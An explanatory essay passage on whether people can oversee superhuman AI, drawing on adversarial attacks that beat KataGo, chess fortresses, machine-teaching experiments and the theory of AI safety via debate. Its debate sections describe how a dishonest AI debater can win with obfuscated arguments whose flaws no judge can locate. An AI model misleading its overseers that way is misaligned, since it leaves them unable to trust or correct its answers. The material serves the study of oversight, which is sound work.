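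Go players changed their habits too. Teachers used to warn against invading a corner at the start of the game, because it gives the opponent a strong wall of stones facing the centre. Programs constantly made this invasion and won, and professionals soon did the same.

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analyzed more than 5.8 million moves from professional Go games played between 1950 and 2021 to measure how play had changed. For each move, they used KataGo, a leading Go program, to compare the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after KataGo's top-rated move. They treated a smaller gap as a sign of a better decision. They counted a move as novel if it created a sequence that had not appeared in any earlier game in the data.

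Go players' decisions had improved little for decades, then became clearly better after programs overtook people in 2016. Novel moves became more common and more closely associated with good decisions. The researchers suggest that the programs encouraged players to abandon tradition and explore. The timing supports this, but professionals also began to train with programs in these years, and some moves that were new to human games must have been copied from programs. The study therefore can't establish how much of the improvement came from better understanding.

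It also uses one program's judgement to decide what counts as improvement. This is sensible when the program is far stronger than any person, but a player who picked up one of KataGo's mistakes would appear to have improved. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) similarly relies on KataGo, measuring the tension in a position by how much the program's forecast of who will own each point changes after extra moves. The measure stayed stable when the researchers made KataGo search more or less deeply, so it probably doesn't depend on chance variation in shallow searches. But this test wouldn't detect a mistake that KataGo made at every depth.

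### Why results were enough

Players could rely on results because the rules define what it means to win, and a chess program can play thousands of games overnight. When a company asks an AI system for a good business strategy, its managers may disagree about what "good" means, or may not learn for ten years whether the strategy worked.

Training also gives programs like KataGo no incentive to mislead the people who read their scores. KataGo learns to estimate its chance of winning by comparing its estimates with game results, so an inflated estimate counts as an error. The history of chess and Go is therefore weak evidence about whether people could judge a system that had learned to impress them by training on their ratings. But if trust based on results fails even in these games, it is probably less safe elsewhere.

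### A blind spot in the best Go programs

It did fail in Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and could get the network's output for any position, but it could not see the network's weights.

The first attacker won on a technicality by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the strict scoring rules used for computers. The researchers stopped this by forbidding KataGo to pass when passing could still affect the result, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games. They trained a new attacker against the repaired version and found a real weakness in KataGo's play.

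The new attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, usually around a small group of the attacker's own, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often doesn't detect the danger until one move before it loses the whole ring.

KataGo chooses moves by searching ahead, and its strength grows with the number of positions it visits. With 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than any person, yet the attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games. With 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. More search helped, but it usually didn't overcome the faulty evaluations the search relied on.

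The attacker is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs. Go players therefore can't be ranked in a single order of strength, because the amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo and KataGo beats the amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and an expert Go player, learned the attacker's method by studying its games. Without a computer's help, he then won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving the program a head start of nine stones, which would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. Others have since used the method against several more top programs.

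An overseer relying on KataGo's record would have had no warning of this weakness. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited the weakness. Opponents had little reason to build such positions, and KataGo's practice games against itself evidently did not prepare it for them. An overseer would have had no warning from KataGo's confidence either, but could have seen the danger on the board by counting the empty points left around the ring. People could therefore catch the mistake in a particular position even though they had not been able to predict it.

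People needed another machine to find the weakness, but they understood it quickly once they had examples. Wang and colleagues also looked for its cause inside the network by comparing two positions that differed by a single stone, so that the ring was complete in one and had a gap in the other. The network's activity was similar until layer 26, where a few components responded very differently. Such comparisons are useful for investigating a known fault, but the researchers knew which positions to compare only because the attacking machine had already found them.

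### Attempts at repair

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. This soon made it almost immune to the original attacker. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences, and trained new attackers against each.

| Program under attack | Positions visited per move | Games won by the attacker |
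|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before any repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, after practice on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, after more practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, after practice on newer attacks too | 65,536 | 56% |
| A version trained through nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| A program with a different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

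All of these attackers used some form of the ring. People find the variations minor and no harder to defend against, but a program that had learned to handle one could still lose to the next. An unrelated trick also got the December 2023 version to give away two stones needlessly. The attacker that used this trick won 91 per cent of games when KataGo made 512 visits per move, which is still enough for superhuman play, but it did less well when KataGo searched more.

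The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds of training, one newly trained attacker won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing, so training on enough varied attacks might eventually protect against new ones. But finding those attacks takes a lot of computing. In the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defender.

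KataGo's developer had suggested that the weakness might come from the design of its network. The network builds up a view of the board from small neighbouring areas, which might have led it to learn a rule for judging whether a group is safe that fails for large groups. To test this, Tseng and colleagues built a strong Go program on a transformer, the design behind language models, and it had the same weakness. They now suspect the training method, because a program that only plays against copies of itself meets opponents with the same misconceptions, much as chess masters did in the queen-and-rook endgame.

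As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a Go program that withstands newly trained attackers, or a test of KataGo's latest networks against such attackers. The newest versions may be harder to beat, but good results against old attacks would not be enough to show that.

### Fortresses

Chess engines have a less dramatic weakness that people found without a machine's help. They can misjudge a fortress, a position in which one side has far fewer pieces but arranges them so that the other can never break through. An engine may rate the position as winning for the stronger side, because that side has extra pieces and the search finds no way for it to lose them. The engine can shuffle its pieces for dozens of moves and still rate the position as winning.

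In 2017 the Penrose Institute, founded by the physicist Roger Penrose, publicised an extreme example. White has only a king and four pawns. Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns, and engines at the time scored the position as an easy win for Black. But Black's king, queen and rooks are stuck behind a wall of pawns, and they stay there as long as White captures nothing. Only the bishops can move, and all three are on dark squares, so they cannot attack light ones. White's king can keep moving between light squares indefinitely, so the game is a draw.

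A person can follow this argument in a minute. It covers every possible continuation at once, whereas a search has to examine them one by one. The position is artificial, and engines have become better at such puzzles, but fortresses also occur in real games. They are among the few cases where a much weaker player can confidently overrule an engine, because she can check the argument herself.

An overseer can also spot a fortress without understanding why it holds. Guid and Bratko, in *Detecting Fortresses in Chess* (2012), noticed that an engine's score normally rises with deeper search when a position is winning, because the engine gets closer to the win. In a fortress, the score stays about the same. The overseer still needs to know that fortresses exist before she would think to look for this sign.

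Different programs can also make up for one another's weaknesses. DeepMind researchers led by Tom Zahavy trained a group of AlphaZero variants to play in different styles (*Diversifying AI*, 2023). Together, the variants solved twice as many difficult puzzles as the ordinary AlphaZero, including positions from the Penrose Institute.

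## Experiments in teaching people what a machine has learned

The record of Go can't show how much professionals improved by understanding the programs and how much by copying them, but teaching experiments can get closer to an answer. Researchers teach one group what a machine has learned about a task, let another group study the task on their own, and test both groups on new cases. If the taught group does better, the machine's knowledge contained something people could use.

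### Weak, strong and ultra-strong learning

In 1988 Michie proposed grading learning programs by what people could learn from them. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) describes his three grades. In weak machine learning, a program gets better at a task as it receives more data but can't explain what it has learned. In strong machine learning, it also expresses what it has learned in symbols that people can read, such as rules. In ultra-strong machine learning, the program must teach people what it has learned well enough to measurably improve their performance.

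Quinlan's chess tree would count as strong, because anyone can read its questions. It was not ultra-strong, at least for the chess master who looked at it and understood nothing. Michie's top grade turns an argument about whether an explanation is clear into a measurement. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, write the effect of an explanation as

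*E* = *C*_explained − *C*_alone,

where *C*_explained is the average accuracy on new problems of people who studied the machine's explanation, and *C*_alone is the average accuracy of similar people who studied only examples. If the two groups score 70 and 60 per cent, the effect is 10 points. The second group is essential because most people improve with practice, whether or not anyone explains anything to them. The effect can also be negative.

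A group led by Stephen Muggleton was the first to meet the standard, in 2018, thirty years after it was set. They used machine-learned rules to help people with a simple classification task.

The measurement doesn't test whether the explanation is faithful, since pupils might also play better for believing invented reasons.

### An expert against a complete table

John Roycroft, a British chess endgame specialist who edited a magazine on the subject, probably made the most patient attempt to learn from a machine. He was a strong player but not a master. He had already learned to win with king and rook against king and knight, an endgame nobody fully understood before a computer solved it, and he made no errors when researchers tested him in 1980.

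Michie's group then chose a harder problem, the endgame of king and two bishops against king and knight (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988, *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*). Chess players had generally assumed that this endgame was a draw, partly because of a defensive formation that Kling and Horwitz published in 1851. At Roycroft's suggestion, Kenneth Thompson computed a tablebase of about 250 million positions, which showed that the bishops nearly always win, though the win can take 66 moves against the best defence.

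Roycroft's paper, *Expert Against Oracle*, reports the experiment in two parts. From October 1984 he studied the endgame by any means he liked, but the only tablebase material he could use was 12 sample lines that Thompson had already extracted. He then played ten test games from won positions and won eight, at 38 per cent of optimal efficiency. In the second part he could consult the tablebase as much as he wanted. For any position it gave him every best move and the number of moves left to the win. Even after this he could not win many of the positions that the tablebase listed as won.

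Roycroft did learn something, as the eight wins show, and Michie and Hayes-Michie call the result partial mastery. He also managed to describe one of the longest wins in five phases. The attacker first frees a trapped piece, which takes about a dozen moves, then drives the defender out of the centre and into the 1851 formation (14 moves), and then breaks the formation up (8 moves). The fourth phase lasts more than 20 moves, which appeared in no textbook. Roycroft could describe it only as complex and fluid, with spells of "excruciating slowness and mystery". In the last dozen moves, the attacker wins the knight.

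Roycroft was one man studying one endgame, and a younger player or a grandmaster might have gone further. He was given answers without reasons and had to turn them into a strategy himself, as he had managed to do for rook against knight. His difficulty shows how little a person may learn from a perfect set of answers, even with years of interest and free access, but it can't show that there was no teachable strategy to find.

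### Phases that may not be there

Michie's group next tried to share the work of translation among more people. In the endgame of queen against two bishops, the longest win takes 71 moves. Roycroft sent one such win to 13 chess masters and endgame specialists, with his five phases for the earlier endgame as a model, and asked them to describe the main features of the play. Only three replied. Michie and Hayes-Michie suspected that the problem had intimidated the rest, though they may have had other reasons, such as being busy.

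The three experts who replied disagreed about the structure of the win. One saw no phases, only some recurring features, such as the queen suddenly moving far away from the other pieces. Another divided the win into four phases, with breaks after moves 5, 24 and 60. The third compared the queen to a dog herding sheep into a pen and saw three phases, with breaks after moves 10 and 43.

The expert whose account had four phases doubted it himself. He was inclined to see the whole win as one long manoeuvre, and wondered whether the shorter ones were "really there". He could recognise each trick in it, but he could find no pattern that would tell a player which trick to use next. He still proposed to devise patterns for teaching, "real or imaginary".

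That might meet Michie's standard, which requires only that players improve. But it would be a poor basis for judging a machine's reasons, and people who explain a language model's behaviour from its outputs alone face a similar problem.

The same expert thought the computer's most useful lesson was much simpler. It had shown that the queen wins unless the defender can reach one particular formation. Players had not known this for certain. A player who knows it will keep trying to win where she might once have agreed to a draw. People can therefore learn from a machine what is possible, even if they can't follow the strategy behind it.

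### A slower win that people can remember

A teacher can also give up on the machine's strategy and look for an easier one that still works. Guid, Možina and colleagues (2009) did this in *Deriving Concepts and Strategies from Chess Tablebases* for the checkmate with bishop and knight against a lone king. With perfect play, this checkmate takes at most 33 moves. Players have 50 moves before the opponent can claim a draw, and even grandmasters have failed to finish within that limit.

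The researchers turned the win into an ordered list of goals. At each turn, the player plays towards the highest goal on the list that she can reach within a few moves. She gives checkmate if she can. If not, she might try to shrink the area open to the enemy king or, if that is impossible too, bring her own king closer. The same combination of subgoals and short search fell inside Michie's human window in the queen-and-rook endgame. Perfect play switches aims whenever that saves a move, so a list that reproduced it exactly would need a great many exceptions. The researchers could leave these out because they had 17 moves to spare and accepted wins that take longer than the tablebase's.

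Chess teachers and grandmasters who evaluated the results approved of them. This is encouraging, but they were judging the teaching material, and Michie's standard requires pupils to improve.

A player who learned such a list would know a strategy that the tablebase doesn't use. She could win the endgame, explain every move, and confirm that a position is winnable by winning it. But if she judged the tablebase's moves by her list, she would mark some of the best as mistakes, because they serve none of her goals. The method also works only where a solution somewhat worse than the machine's is good enough. It would have been useless to a player with 50 moves to win an endgame that needs 66.

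### Explanations that left people worse off

The Island Game tests whether explanations help non-experts. It has nine territories on three islands, and each territory holds one or more resources. Two players take turns claiming territories, and a player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The game is equivalent to noughts and crosses, since every winning set of three corresponds to a line on the grid.

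Ai and colleagues designed the disguise after three trials with ordinary noughts and crosses showed no consistent effect. The participants were university students, German schoolchildren and online workers. The researchers thought many of the adults already played too well to improve, and that the explanations had overwhelmed the children.

A program learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. It started with the concept of a pair, which means two of a player's marks in a line whose third place is free. The rule for winning in two moves is to make two pairs at once while the opponent has none. The opponent can't win immediately and can block only one pair, so the player completes the other. Under the rule for winning in three moves, the player first makes a single pair, which the opponent must block. She chooses it so that she can then make two pairs at once while the opponent still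 has none.

Ai and colleagues predicted which rules would help by giving Michie's idea a more exact form, which they call a cognitive window. It has two limits:

- **Complexity of the rules.** They picture a learner as searching through all the sets of rules she might be hearing about. If each rule can take any of *m* forms, refers to at most *j* conditions and draws on *p* basic concepts, there are *m*^*n* × *p*^((1+*j*)*n*) possible sets of *n* rules. In the Island Game *m* is 4 and both *j* and *p* are 2, so the formula reduces to 32^*n*. Two rules give 1,024 possibilities, four give about a million and seven give about 34 billion. Beyond some limit, which varies from group to group, they expect an explanation to do harm.
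- **Memory needed to apply them.** They add up the symbols a person has to keep track of while working through a rule. A board of nine places, for example, costs ten units, one for the board and one for each place. If using the rule costs no less than working out the answer from the basic rules of the game, they expect the explanation to bring no benefit.

In the main trial, 90 online workers answered 15 questions, trained on nine examples and answered 15 more. The questions were divided equally between wins in one, two and three moves, and the last 15 were rotated or flipped versions of the first 15. Everyone saw the right answers during training, and some people also saw explanations in words and pictures. The analysis covers the 58 people whose first scores were close to the average, 29 with explanations and 29 without.

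| Type of question | Rule compared with the window | Result for the 29 with explanations, against the 29 without |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | No easier to apply than the basic rules | No better |
| Win in two moves | Inside both limits | Better (*p* = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | Seven rules when written out in full, so too complex | Worse (*p* = 0.005) |

The *p* values give the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect. The two groups started out equally good at two-move and three-move wins, so the explanation of the longer strategy seems to have made people play worse. Ai and colleagues think people learned only part of the strategy. That is plausible, because a player who remembers to make one pair but forgets why may well do worse than one who just looks at the board.

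Most people could not say what they had learned, even when the explanations helped. When the researchers asked some of the online workers to describe their strategy for two-move wins, only 2 of 37 answers from those who had seen explanations were good, compared with 1 of 33 from those who had not. Nobody gave a good description of a three-move win. A trial with university students was inconclusive because only nine students qualified for the analysis, seven of them in the same group.

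The evidence for the harm is stronger than the evidence for the theory explaining it. Ai and colleagues estimated the limit on complexity (two rules for the online workers and four for the students) from how much of the strategy participants could describe afterwards, so they used the same experiment to set the limit and to support it. Three-move wins are also harder than two-move wins for reasons unrelated to the number of rules. A better test would set the limit in advance and apply it to a different game.

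If the harm is real, it matters for any oversight method that gives reviewers explanations. These players did worse than people who never had an explanation, even though they could have ignored theirs. Developers might therefore be wrong to assume that an explanation is at worst useless.

### Teaching in the right order

A strategy that is too large to teach at once may be teachable in pieces. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, novices with no programming background learned to sort objects by weight, using only a balance that compares two at a time. An efficient method is merge sort, which combines short ordered rows into longer ones by repeatedly comparing the lightest object left in each. People who learned to merge two rows before learning to sort did better at sorting than people who learned in the opposite order. Some of them rediscovered the idea of dividing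 the problem and combining the results. Those who also saw machine-generated explanations of merging adapted their sorting strategies and did better still.

This suggests that a person's window is not fixed. A concept she has already mastered takes up less room in the next explanation, much as a chess master can remember a whole board by grouping the pieces into familiar chunks. But someone has to find parts that make sense on their own. This was easy for merge sort because people invented the algorithm. Parts chosen by experts can still be hard to understand, as Shapiro's chess trees were.

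### Explanations written by language models

For these experiments, researchers wrote explanation templates by hand for each game, which would be far too slow for large-scale oversight. Language models can explain almost anything in seconds, so in 2025 Ai and colleagues tested whether explanations written by these models could teach people.

The strategy was a general one for finding faults, such as the single faulty part in an electrical circuit. Each test rules out some of the possible faults, and the best test splits them as evenly as possible. If there are eight possible faults, a test that divides them four and four always leaves four, which provides one bit of information. A test that separates one fault from the other seven provides only 0.54 bits on average, because it usually leaves seven.

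A logic program learned this strategy from examples. Two code-trained language models translated the program into English, and a third model turned their translations into an explanation for people with no technical background. Three AI judges scored these explanations higher than ones a model had written without the translations. For the Island Game and merge sort, the judges also preferred explanations produced by the same method to the researchers' handwritten templates, although people had actually learned from some of those templates.

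For one of the three lessons, the human experts who made the final selection passed over several explanations that the judges had scored highly, because these did not account for the circuit's structure and were therefore wrong.

Of the 144 people analysed, 40 studied alone, 62 received the selected AI explanations, and 42 received short explanations by a human expert. Everyone then chose tests for faulty circuits and for two problems with the same underlying structure, a blocked system of water pipes and a search for a number in an ordered list. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three tasks (*p* = 0.32 for circuits, 0.85 for pipes and 0.41 for lists).

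When the researchers divided people by how well they did on their first question, they found that the expert's explanations had helped the higher scorers with circuits, but the AI explanations had not. They looked for this pattern after the main test found nothing, and a single question is a crude measure of ability, so the result needs a new trial. They suggest the difference arose because the expert gave the main rule in a few words, while the models wrote at length. The judges' instructions may have encouraged longer explanations, since the criteria included depth, creativity and level of detail.

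Groups of this size could easily miss a small benefit, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones might teach better. The failure also can't be due to a non-human strategy, because people understand "split the possibilities in half" within a minute and use it in guessing games. Other models rated the explanations highly, but people learned no more from them than from practice.

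This result shows a risk in using AI to check whether AI explanations are good enough for people. Judges trained on similar text may all rate thorough, well-organised prose highly, and two of the three judges in this trial had also written some of the explanations. A developer who relied on their scores would have expected the AI explanations to teach best, and only the test on people showed that they didn't.

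### New ideas from AlphaZero

Experiments in which ordinary people learn small games can't show whether the best human experts can learn anything from a machine. AlphaZero, which learned chess without seeing a human game, is a good test case. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that many human chess concepts can nevertheless be decoded from its network's internal activity. The network therefore probably uses some of the same concepts as people, which raises the question of whether it also has concepts that people lack.

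Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched for concepts that people did not already have. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's activity, which is a long list of numbers for each position. To find one, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with lines it had considered and rejected. They looked for a direction *v* such that

*v* · *z*_chosen ≥ *v* · *z*_rejected

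at each step, where *z* is the network's activity and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. In other words, positions in the chosen line should contain more of the concept than positions in the rejected one. Many directions can satisfy this, so the method prefers those that use as few of the numbers as possible.

Such a direction may not represent a meaningful concept, so the researchers applied two filters. To test teachability, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that strongly showed the concept, then checked whether it chose the stronger version's moves more often in new positions of the same kind. To test novelty, they checked whether they could reconstruct the concept more accurately from the network's activity in AlphaZero's own games than from its activity in human games. The teachability filter removed 97.6 per cent of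 the candidates, and the novelty filter removed 27.1 per cent of the rest, leaving about 17 of every 1,000.

Four grandmasters then took part in a three-stage study. They first chose moves in positions that showed some of the surviving concepts, next studied AlphaZero's choices and calculations for those positions, and finally chose moves in new positions with the same concepts. They received no explanation in words, because nobody had words for the concepts.

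| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 42 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 25 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 17 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6 |

All four improved. In the later journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) conclude that machines can discover new knowledge and teach it at the highest human level. This result is the best evidence so far that people can benefit from something in a superhuman system's network that no person had put there or named.

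The sample is small. The percentages fit tests of 12 positions for three of the players and 16 for the fourth. If those were the test sizes, the players improved by five, three, two and one positions, and their combined score rose from 13 correct out of 52 to 24. If each player were equally likely to get better or worse, all four would improve by luck in about one in 16 studies.

The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised on similar positions without seeing AlphaZero's calculations, so it falls short of the strict form of Michie's standard. The players might have improved because the later positions were slightly easier, or because they noticed that the answers tended to be moves they would normally dismiss and started to look for surprising moves in general. Looking for surprising moves would not mean that they had learned the particular concepts. A larger study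 could separate these explanations by testing some players on concepts they had not practised.

### What the filter removed

Grandmasters saw only concepts that had already passed a test of teachability, so the study can show that people can learn some of AlphaZero's new ideas but can't estimate how many. Failing the test also doesn't prove that people could never learn a concept. Many of the 97.6 per cent of candidates that failed were probably accidents of the search with no meaning for anyone, but others may have been real concepts that the weaker network needed more examples to learn.

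The pupil used in the filter was a neural network with the same design as its teacher. People may be unable to learn some concepts that it learned easily, because they can't adjust millions of weights a little at a time. It may also have failed to learn concepts that a grandmaster would grasp from one good example.

A different chess network gives some reason to think that a large part of what such networks learn is unfamiliar to people. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network of 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper layers that contribute most to its strength. They describe the deeper representations as alien. The network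 may instead simply use familiar concepts early on and discard them once it has narrowed down its choice of move.

Researchers who want to enrich human chess can reasonably ignore whatever they fail to teach, because a few new ideas are a gain and missing the rest does no harm. An overseer can't choose her cases this way, because the decision she has to approve may depend on a concept that the filter removed. No experiment has yet tested whether people can learn those concepts.

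## What the theory of debate can guarantee

An overseer who cannot learn a system's concepts might still judge its answers with help from a second system that has the same concepts. In a debate, the two systems argue in front of a human judge who knows less than either of them. The judge only has to decide which system won the argument and doesn't need to understand how they found their answers. Researchers have tried to prove that the truthful side will win, and their proofs show what debaters and judges would have to be able to do for that to happen.

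### From a large question to one small step

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes using debate to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly. Two systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. Developers train the systems on the judge's verdicts. If this teaches them that true answers win, they can later answer questions without a debate.

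The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A full comparison would cover many other things, such as beaches and prices, but the debate follows a single line of objections until the judge can settle the point in dispute. If both debaters chose their best objections, that line is evidence about the lines they didn't pursue. Similarly, an amateur who can't evaluate the moves of two Go masters can still count the score at the end.

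In a mathematical example adapted from theirs, Alice claims that there are 19 primes from 1 to 64, when there are 18. She has to divide her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong. They repeat this with the half he picks until the dispute is about a single number.

| Range in dispute | Alice's total | How she divides it | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
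| 1–64 | 19 | 11 up to 32, 8 above | 33–64 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 4 up to 48, 4 above | 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 2 up to 56, 2 above | 49–56 |
| 49–56 | 2 | 1 up to 52, 1 above | 49–52 |
| 49–52 | 1 | 0 up to 50, 1 above | 51–52 |
| 51–52 | 1 | 51 is prime, 52 is not | 51 |

The judge finds that 51 is 3 × 17, so Bob wins. She has checked six additions and one number. For the primes up to a trillion, she would need about 40 rounds. If Alice had given the true total, Bob would have had no false half to pick.

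The judge can check these steps even if the debaters counted the primes by a method no person could follow. But Bob had to know at every stage which half was wrong.

### What the complexity result assumes

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory it takes to solve them, to ask how hard a question debate could settle. They replaced the judge with a program *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. If one AI system can hand this judge a solution to check, she can settle the problems in a class called NP, which includes very large sudoku puzzles. With two debaters, she can settle any question *q* whose answer is "yes" exactly when

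∃*x*₁ ∀*x*₂ ∃*x*₃ … *H*(*q*, *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, …) = yes.

In words, Alice can make an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she can respond, and so on until the judge agrees with her. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of all problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in a board game of limited length, and most computer scientists believe it is much larger than NP.

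The result means that a judge's limited computing power need not limit the questions she can settle. But it assumes that the judge never makes a mistake, that the question breaks down into steps she can check, and that both debaters play perfectly, which could take more computation than any real machine can perform. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and leave the question of whether people are good enough judges to experiments.

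"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment in which the judge was a simple image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were random, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4 per cent of the time. When an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9 per cent of the time. These debaters saw more than the judge did, and that advantage is easier to arrange than an advantage in reasoning.

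People can sometimes reason correctly about concepts they don't understand. Someone who learns that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and that forgetful functors and left adjoints are unique, can conclude that the free functor is unique without knowing what a functor is. However, Irving and colleagues note that people routinely reason with complex concepts that nobody can formalise. An AI system may also weigh evidence by methods that people don't yet have. It would first need to convince the judge that those methods are sound, and Irving and colleagues accept that this might be impossible.

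### Flaws that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported a serious problem that arose when people debated physics questions under rules based on this proposal. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong. A judge who checks 10 steps at random has a 1 per cent chance of finding the flaw, and she would have to check 500 for an even chance, so she relies on the honest debater to point it out. But he may know only that the conclusion is wrong, and then he can truthfully tell her only that each step has a small chance of being the wrong one.

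A dishonest debater can make the same complaint about a sound argument of 1,000 steps. In both cases the judge sees a long argument in which nearly every step she checks is right. Barnes and Christiano call a flawed argument of this kind an obfuscated argument.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number set as a factoring challenge. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater can argue that it is prime because it has no factor below some number *X* and none above it. One of these claims must be false. If the dishonest debater kept dividing the range this way, an honest debater who could always tell which claim was false could factor the number.

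Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work, because a judge could learn that testing for primes is much easier than factoring. Ordinary questions worried them more. They believed they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. In their method, the debater repeatedly picks a related claim that is probably true if his answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if his answer is wrong. If his answer is wrong and he makes ten independent claims like this, the chance that all ten are true is about one in 1,000. He will almost certainly have assumed something false that helps his case, and even he doesn't know which claim is false.

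Long honest arguments look weak for a related reason. If a judge is 99.9 per cent sure of each of 1,000 independent steps, she should be only 37 per cent sure that every step is correct.

A system whose knowledge is intuitive is especially vulnerable to long arguments whose flaws it can't locate. Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowledge gained by step-by-step reasoning from knowledge gained by generalising from data. Suppose one of the nurses who could recognise infections but not explain how hears a long physiological argument that a sick baby is healthy. She can tell from experience that the conclusion is wrong but not which step to attack, because the argument isn't made of the signs she recognises. A neural network that reaches its answer by adding up thousands of heuristics would be in the same position. It might be right far more often than the judge and still lose the debate, or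 win only by luck.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted only with arguments that are short enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. They think many important decisions can't be justified by arguments of either kind.

### Writing out every step

In 2024 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras responded with doubly-efficient debate. One debater writes out the whole calculation in steps a person could judge. The other repeats each step and stops the debate at the first wrong one, and the judge checks only that step. The honest opponent never has to search for a hard-to-find flaw, because every step is written out and quick to check.

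The drawback is the length of the argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) compares it to requiring a programmer to document how and why every piece of the code works, thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. In the original form of debate, the programmer would have to explain only the few lines that a critic questioned. A system that reached its answer by intuition would have no argument to write down and would have to construct one, which could take vastly more work than finding the answer.

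The protocol also has a version for steps that depend on human judgement, which varies from person to person. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) sets it out in full. One debater states the probability of each result, and the two debaters jointly generate a random number to select the result the argument uses, so that neither can choose a convenient one. If they disagree about a probability, the judge estimates it from repeated judgements. With the constants in the proof, this would take around 20 million judgements for a single dispute, even in the most favourable case. Better analysis might reduce the number, but the proof is a long way from a procedure that human judges could follow.

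### Estimating where a flaw might be

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) keep the short arguments of the original proposal but no longer ask the opponent to find the flaw. Their protocol, prover-estimator debate, works as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into a few subclaims that together support it.
2. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and states whether Bob's probability for it is too low or too high.
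4. They repeat the process with that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

In the last round, Alice's reward is

*s* × (*v* − *p*),

where *p* is Bob's probability, *v* is 1 if the judge finds the subclaim true and 0 if she finds it false, and *s* is +1 if Alice called the probability too low and −1 if she called it too high. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. In earlier rounds, Bob's next set of probabilities takes the place of the judge's verdict, so Alice also earns something for catching him in an inconsistency. She gets a further small reward at the start if Bob finds her original answer likely.

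Suppose Alice divides the same 1,000-step argument into ten parts, each part into ten smaller parts, and each of those into ten single steps. Bob knows there is one flaw but not where it is. He puts the probability that a part is sound at 90 per cent in the first round, 99 per cent in the second and 99.9 per cent in the third. If Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, she will pick a sound step 999 times out of 1,000, and each time she can gain 0.001 by calling Bob's probability too low. The other time, she will pick the flawed step and lose 0.999. On average, she gains nothing from obfuscation.

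But Bob could give the same probabilities when Alice's argument is sound. She would then win only 0.001 for being completely honest, which is hardly enough to train on. The protocol therefore works only for arguments that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε whenever each subclaim has probability at most ε of being wrong.

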